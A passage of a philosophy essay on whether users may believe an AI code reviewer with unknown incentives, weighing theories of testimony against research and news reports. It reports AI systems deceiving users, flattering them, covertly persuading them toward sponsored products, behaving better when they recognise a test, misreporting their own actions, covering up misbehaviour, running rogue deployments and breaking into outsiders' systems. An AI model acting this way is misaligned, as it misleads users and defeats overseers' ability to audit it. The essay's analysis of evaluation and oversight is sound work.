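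Some of the fall in covert actions may have come from models recognising tests rather than from better conduct in general. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and in one experimental training run the rate of such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Apollo and OpenAI found evidence that models act covertly less often when they treat a situation as a test, so they could not rule out this explanation.

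It is disputable whether "deception" is the right word here. If a machine can't be insincere, as Williams argued, no output is strictly a lie. The models' sensitivity to wording also raises a doubt about the MASK method, since a model that gives one answer to a neutral question and another under pressure may have no settled view to conceal. The benchmark partly allows for this by separating out cases where it detects no belief. Some tests also resemble requests to play a part, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving the audience.

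The dispute matters less to the programmer than to philosophers of mind. If an operator's instructions lead a system to report "no flaw" whatever it finds, she is misled whether or not the system meant to mislead her. Knowing which description is right would still help her predict when false reports are likely. Errors should be most common on hard code, falsehoods an operator requested should appear where they serve the operator's interests, and a system with its own goals might be accurate except where a falsehood served those goals.

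Contrived tests may also exaggerate the problem. MASK gives models a reason to lie, which most users' requests don't. The evidence on ordinary questions is more reassuring, since even the travel assistants with a commercial instruction rarely misstated facts. A user who asks a leading model a plain factual question in which nobody else has an interest will usually get a true answer. But if models behave better when they recognise a test, contrived tests can understate the problem, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

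### Whether readers notice

People could protect themselves from slanted answers if they noticed them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 regular readers of e-books, who each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote in one of five ways. Afterwards they asked each participant whether anything had steered the choice and, if so, toward which books. They scored detection as the share of the named books that were actually sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who noticed no bias.

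| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

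A chatbot that hid its aim persuaded fewer people than the openly persuasive one, but it still persuaded far more than the search engine, and hardly anyone detected it. Labels and a warning roughly doubled the detection score but did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book. Detection failed mainly because people didn't suspect anything. Only 22.3 per cent of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot noticed a bias, but about 80 per cent of the books named by those who did were sponsored.

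The participants had little at stake, and because the sponsored books were chosen at random, picking one wasn't necessarily a mistake. People might be warier with a large purchase. Still, *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study with a similar result, in which users often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in chatbot answers and sometimes preferred the answers that didn't disclose them.

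Knowing that a machine wrote a reply doesn't seem to protect people from sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic reply had much the same effect whether participants were told it came from a person or from an AI system. It had more effect on those who thought the adviser was objective.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An accurate adviser can be persuasive too. But if a system could make a case for either side that most people would find convincing, the persuasiveness of its case is weak evidence of which side is right.

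### Incentives that remain unknown

Much of the evidence that would show which incentives shape an AI system's outputs is private. Šekrst could trace the models' self-descriptions only because their developers had published the data and the intermediate versions. The makers of the leading commercial systems don't publish these, and an operator can keep its standing instructions secret from users. Salvi and colleagues note that it is hard to audit a system without access to its objectives, constraints and logs.

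Detecting a small slant also takes many verified cases, even for someone with full access. Suppose that an honest reviewer misses 5 per cent of security flaws and a slightly slanted one misses 10 per cent. An auditor who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the slanted reviewer, and at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest one, needs about 180 code changes known to be flawed. If 30 per cent of changes are flawed, the auditor must have about 600 checked by hand to find that many. A single user will never see enough verified cases.

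We know least about whether AI systems have goals of their own. Outsiders can read training data if a company releases it, but they can only infer goals from behaviour. The behaviour they can most easily study occurs in tests, which some models recognise as tests.

None of these studies measured whether AI reviews of live code are biased toward reassurance. The programmer could use a rate from another task, but in the flight experiment, leading models given the same kind of instruction recommended sponsored flights at rates from 28 to 83 per cent, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's even on the same task. She would also be assuming that security reviews resemble flight bookings and that someone had given her system a similar instruction.

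## Which account permits belief in an AI source with unknown incentives

The experiments don't give the programmer a rate of bias that she can apply to her own review, so whether she may believe it depends on how much each account of testimony lets her do without one. The accounts are easier to compare on several statements than on one. Suppose that in a single afternoon the same AI system tells her three things:

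- The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War, dates from 1648.
- Her change to the password handling has no security flaw.
- Its only aim in reviewing code is to find flaws.

Hardly anyone gains if she has the wrong date for the Peace of Westphalia, and she has probably checked similar answers before. An incentive could easily affect the review, which she can't check. The system's statement about its own aims is the most vulnerable to bias, because whatever slants the reviews may also slant that statement, and she has never been able to compare such a statement with the facts.

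| Account | What it requires | Met when incentives are unknown? | What would meet it for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global reductionism | Reasons, not resting on testimony, to think statements of this general kind mostly true | Date: yes. Review: only if it is a typical AI statement. Aims: no | Checked samples that include statements somebody has an incentive to slant |
| Local reductionism | Such reasons about this system, on this subject and occasion | Date: yes. Review: no. Aims: no | Unannounced checks of live reviews by someone with no stake in the result |
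| Anti-reductionism without monitoring | No undefeated defeater | If the right covers AI: date, yes; review, arguably; aims, only for a user who knows nothing about training | Nothing more, unless she learns that such reviews are often slanted |
| Anti-reductionism with monitoring | The same, and readiness to notice signs of unreliability | If the right covers AI: date, yes; review, only on a lenient reading; aims, no | Something she would notice if the review were slanted, such as tests she can rerun |
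| Reliabilism, hearer's process only | She accepts AI reports in a way that mostly gives true beliefs | Date: yes. Review: depends on how one describes the process. Aims: probably not | A habit of accepting only kinds of report that usually prove true |
| Reliabilism, speaker's process too | The system also produces the report reliably | Date: yes. Review: perhaps, but she can't tell. Aims: probably not | Training that makes "no flaw" depend on the code |
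| Lackey's mixed account | A source that is in fact reliable, and a modest reason of the hearer's own | Date: yes. Review: perhaps, but she can't tell. Aims: no | A reliable system and a few reviews that she has confirmed |
| Affective trust | A sensible presumption that the speaker will respond to her need for the truth | No, for all three | Evidence that her reliance makes the system more accurate |
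| Assurance | A speaker who takes responsibility for the statement | No, for all three | A person or company that answers for this report |

The affective trust and assurance accounts don't permit her to believe even the date, although someone who has checked many such answers is plainly justified in believing the next one. Defenders can fairly say that she relies on the system as she would on an almanac, and that their accounts describe something else. But then the accounts don't help her decide which AI outputs to believe.

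### What a record of true answers supports

Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, examines five ways in which people judge unfamiliar sources and argues that most of them fail for chatbots. A chatbot can't be an authority, he thinks, because it models how people talk and not the things they talk about. Its style is no guide either, since it writes like an expert whether or not it is right, whereas people who sound like physicists usually know some physics. Checking plausibility can rule out absurd answers, but a plausible answer may still be a guess, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish assertions from guesses. Consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one.

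The fifth method, calibration, is to check a source on the parts of a topic one knows and then trust it on the rest. Magnus found that ChatGPT could give a pretty good answer about the argument from inductive risk, which is much discussed in the philosophy of science, and then a flatly wrong one about the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by that name. In one exchange it said that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out at the same point as the reader's, but Magnus argues that a chatbot's success on one topic is little indication of how it will do on the next.

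The programmer has weak evidence for the global reductionist's premise that AI statements are mostly true. It comes largely from answers like the one about Westphalia, which she could check and which nobody had a reason to slant. A good record on famous treaties supports the date 1648 but not much else.

Magnus worked with a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Newer systems can search the web and run programs, which weakens his claim that they have only words. His remark that chatbots are moving targets still holds. A developer may retrain or adjust a system between conversations, so last month's reviews may in effect come from a different reviewer. A local reductionist needs reasons to trust the current one, and users often don't know when it changed.

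Magnus, adapting a rule from the sociologist Harry Collins, concludes that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. This is stricter than Fricker's reductionism, under which "She seemed perfectly normal" is an acceptable defence. His example of reasonable trust in a machine is believing, without checking, an online shop's website when it says that a product is out of stock. He doesn't explain why this is reasonable, but he easily could, since shops don't normally turn away sales. He would have less reason to believe the same website if it said that only two were left.

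*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly holds that it is rational to defer to a system that has proved reliable, suits the subject and is open about its limits, and that users may reasonably withhold deference if the training data are opaque, the record is poor or biases keep recurring. Read strictly, the condition about training data would rule out deferring to most leading commercial systems, even about Westphalia. That seems too strong, since a user who has checked a hundred dates doesn't need to see the data. Opacity matters much more for the review, because any evidence of a slant would be in the training records.

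### Noticing when something is wrong

The master's thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) applies reductionism, anti-reductionism and Lackey's account to language models and concludes that a belief based only on a model's output is unjustified under all three. These verdicts are harsher than those in the table.

The argument about reductionism starts from Fricker's idea that a hearer should explain why the speaker said what he did. People sometimes decline to answer because they don't know, which makes the answers they do give more credible. A language model nearly always answers, so the fact that it answered is poor evidence that it has the answer. This is a good reason to doubt the review but a weaker reason to doubt the date, because the best explanation of a long run of correct dates is that the training text recorded them correctly.

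On monitoring, DuVall argues that a user can't read a model's tone or body language and so misses cues that would make her suspicious. But in the lie detection experiments, people who had such cues did little better than guessing, so a user loses little without them. DuVall also points out that people form beliefs in similar ways, so they can ask whether they would have come to the same belief as a speaker. They can't do this with a system that picks likely next words, and DuVall suggests that knowing how it works might always be a defeater. This goes too far, because a description of a person's brain cells firing would sound no more reassuring. The programmer does lack knowledge of when AI reviewers go wrong, whereas she knows that anglers exaggerate and that witnesses misjudge speeds. She would notice a review that discussed a function her code doesn't contain, but not one that was biased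 toward approving her code, so she meets the monitoring requirement only on its lenient reading.

DuVall's objection concerns Lackey's condition on the hearer's surroundings. In Lackey's example, which is much like Goldberg's room full of liars, a man called Marvin asks what city he is in and happens to pick the only honest person in Smithville. DuVall thinks users of language models are in Marvin's position, because studies have found the models unreliable on a wide range of topics. But whether a user is in that position depends on the topic. If the people of Smithville lied about everything except the name of their city, Marvin could safely ask any of them where he was. A user who asks a model about famous dates is in a similarly safe position. Nobody knows whether the same is true of a user who asks for security reviews, so the table's entry is "perhaps".

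The thesis also argues that a language model can be a credible expert, because it could meet eight of eleven criteria for expertise, including a good track record and consistent answers. DuVall offers several explanations of why a credible expert would not be a credible ordinary source, and notes that the criteria concern only results. An AI reviewer that slanted only its unchecked reports could meet all eight, so meeting them doesn't help the programmer decide whether to believe it.

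Another of DuVall's explanations is that the owners of these systems ultimately want money rather than truth, which may itself be a defeater. But a motive is a reason to doubt only the statements that serve it, which is why passengers can believe a profit-seeking railway's announcements. Reassuring reviews and flattering accounts of a system's aims could well serve a wish for profit, but giving one date for the Peace of Westphalia rather than another hardly would.

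### Whether the presumptive right extends to AI

The two anti-reductionist rows depend on whether the right to believe what one is told covers AI systems. The strongest argument that it does starts from what users would lose by refusing to believe them. Suppose a user gets twenty factual answers a day, nineteen of them true, and needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 100 minutes a day, and rejecting them all would mean giving up nineteen truths to avoid one error. Anti-reductionists already let her believe human strangers, whose motives she rarely knows either.

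The defender can add that nothing in the idea of testimony requires a human speaker. Cummins (2026) argues in *Can Machines Testify?* that restricting testimony to humans reflects intuitive bias, not a structural feature of testimony. Burge's argument applies to any intelligible message, and he extended it to computer print-outs. Petruzella observes that people who trust AI outputs more on subjects where the system has a better record are already adjusting its credibility as they do with witnesses. If so, anyone who denies AI systems the default trust that every stranger receives must give a reason beyond the fact that they are machines.

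Opponents can point out that believing strangers by default works because people usually say what they think unless something tempts them not to, have internalised norms of truthfulness, and feel shame when caught lying. A hearer needn't know these facts, but the policy depends on them. Human experts also work under institutions that keep them honest. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues mention peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty.

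According to Reynolds, a language model inherits the artifacts of testimonial practice, such as the sentences people wrote while following its norms, but not the standing of a participant. This matters particularly to anti-reductionists because, as Almotahari explains, they justify beliefs by a principle unique to testimony. If a model's output isn't testimony, the principle doesn't apply to it.

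The number of people who rely on one system also matters. Strangers' motives vary, so a traveller whom one stranger misdirects will probably get honest directions from the next. A system that leans towards reassurance does so for all its users, and if they believed it by default they would all be wrong together. A default right to believe the system would also give whoever controlled it more reason to slant its answers, since they would know that users believed it without evidence.

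Nobody can check every answer, but that doesn't mean users need no evidence. The user with twenty answers a day could check one of them, chosen at random, in five minutes and accept the rest based on that sample. She hardly needs a presumptive right to believe the system when this method works, as it does for well-known dates. Sampling doesn't work for the programmer's review or the system's statement about its aims, and the facts about people that support the right are missing in those cases too. On present evidence, the right should not extend to AI systems.

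The hardest case for this conclusion is a user who has had no chance to check anything, such as someone who asks a phone how to stop heavy bleeding. An anti-reductionist will say that she may believe the answer. A reductionist can say that she should act on it because waiting is worse, and that acting on advice doesn't require believing it.

### Justified without being able to tell

Reliabilists can avoid the dispute about rights. Marchal and colleagues similarly remark that AI systems can give justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as they reliably track it. If the process behind the speaker's testimony counts toward the hearer's justification, and the programmer has no defeater, her belief is justified if training made the system a reliable reviewer of live code and unjustified if training taught it to satisfy users.

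Nothing on her screen shows which of these happened. If her manager asks whether she may rely on the review, she can only answer that she may if the system is reliable. An auditor might show a year later that it was, and the reliabilist would conclude that she had been justified all along, but she had to decide on the day of the release. Developers can use reliabilism to decide what kind of system to build. It also permits a user to believe a reliable system, but to find out whether hers is reliable, she needs the evidence that a local reductionist would have asked for.

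When an AI system makes a statement about its own aims, the process that produces the statement would have to connect it with those aims. Šekrst takes two conditions for this from the epistemology of testimony. The words must be about the system that produces them (reference), and the state they describe must help to produce them (causation). In the models Šekrst studied, outputs failed the reference condition before the later stages of training, and later outputs failed the causation condition because they showed no dependence on the models' states. If commercial systems are similar, the statement "My only aim is to find flaws" might be true, but that aim would not have helped to produce it.

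Systems can also be wrong about their own actions. Magnus recalls a lawyer who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the cases it had given him were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. The cases did not exist, and a judge later fined two lawyers for citing them. Records of what a system did can expose such a falsehood, but they need protection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. There is no such record of a system's aims, so a false statement about them is harder to expose.

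### The developer's word

The developer could supply much of the missing evidence, because it has the training records and knows how it scored the system's answers, but its assurances about its own model are also testimony from an interested source.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, conceded part of this in an essay of September 2026. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball 2026) quotes his remark about the company's published reports on its models, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Milgrom's salesman has the same choice, but his buyer knows what he could have shown her. Most readers of a safety report don't know what it could have contained, so they can't draw conclusions from what it leaves out.

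Developers also choose how to explain what they report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by a critic, Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter that Anthropic wrote to Congress after its Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems. In the letter, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals, in effect making the third of the system's claims on its behalf. Anthropic later walked the letter back. The explanation may have been correct, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had a reason to offer it either way.

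Amodei's concession goes against his company's interest, but like the car dealer's remark about the scratch, it may also lead people to trust his larger claims. His offer to give outsiders access is better evidence than any admission, because it makes a false claim more likely to be discovered.

### Outside evaluators

In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the access that employees have, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent. The evaluators' tasks would include assessing whether the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents and examining models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Apollo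 Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is insufficient because some of the worst risks arise inside the company before release, many depend on its procedures as much as on the model, and the model may recognise the tests.

These commitments were promises by interested parties, and the following weeks gave some evidence of how reliable they were. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided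 what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve whole reports but did redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

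Evaluators have interests as well. The companies choose who examines them, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may not be fully independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should make it less dependent on any one developer. But donors who fund the study of AI risks may not want to hear that the risks are small.

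METR's findings are some evidence of how it handles these pressures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which they would run without authorisation, but couldn't have made these robust. The companies probably would not have published this themselves. Mowshowitz reports that later in the year METR questioned the method of one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. METR would not have included both the criticism and the agreement if it wanted only to please developers or only to alarm people.

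A programmer who reads such findings is still relying on testimony, but from a source that has its own access to the system and less to gain. This satisfies Fricker's standard, which rules out only trusting a speaker on the speaker's own word. But the findings concern other questions. The Decoder reported that in June Amodei called for compulsory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate these risks. None of these tests would cover whether ordinary code reviews are biased towards good news. Evaluators who look for hidden goals may tell her something about one possible source of bias, the system's own aims, but they will learn little about the business that offers her the system and writes its standing instructions.

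The method could still help her. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims that developers make. For example, a developer could claim that its reviewer misses no more flaws in live code than in test code. An evaluator could test this with unannounced checks of live reviews, and the result would bear directly on her report. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

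### Evidence from inside the model

An evaluator might also look for bias directly. Marchal and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations behind a model's behaviour, will one day let auditors check how a model weighs evidence. Researchers can already alter a model's internal state as it runs and see which information determined its answer. An auditor could use this method to find out whether a report of "no flaw" depended on the code or on signs that the user hoped for good news. If the auditor could also identify an aim inside the model, and found that changing it changed the model's report of its aims, that report would begin to meet Šekrst's causation condition.

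This evidence wouldn't depend on the system's sincerity, which makes it attractive when a user doesn't know the system's incentives. But Marchal and colleagues caution that the methods may not scale to the largest models and that some computations may not correspond to human concepts. The programmer would also have to take somebody's word for the results. For a commercial system, only people given access by the developer can obtain them.

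The reasoning a system writes out for its users is a poor substitute, because it may be a rationalisation after the fact, and Marchal and colleagues cite research in which users relied too much on a system merely because it gave an explanation. They ask for conclusions that others can prove wrong. A system should report what it examined, which tools it used and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. If the review read "no flaw, provided that the server limits login attempts", the programmer could check whether the server does so.

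### Penalties for the developer

Penalties could give a user a reason to believe a developer whose motives she doubts. The oversight that companies accepted in September is voluntary. Amodei's June proposal went further and would let a government agency block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A user who relies on their willingness has to judge their character, but if the law requires them to hold the model back, she needs to know only that the penalty is likely enough and large enough to deter them from breaking it.

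Lawmakers could penalise false statements to evaluators, which would make a developer's assurances more credible, including those about how it trained its reviewer. If they instead penalised every flaw that a reviewer missed, they would push developers towards alarmist systems. The programmer would then see many false alarms, but she would have much better reason than she has now to believe an all-clear, because it would go against the system's incentive.
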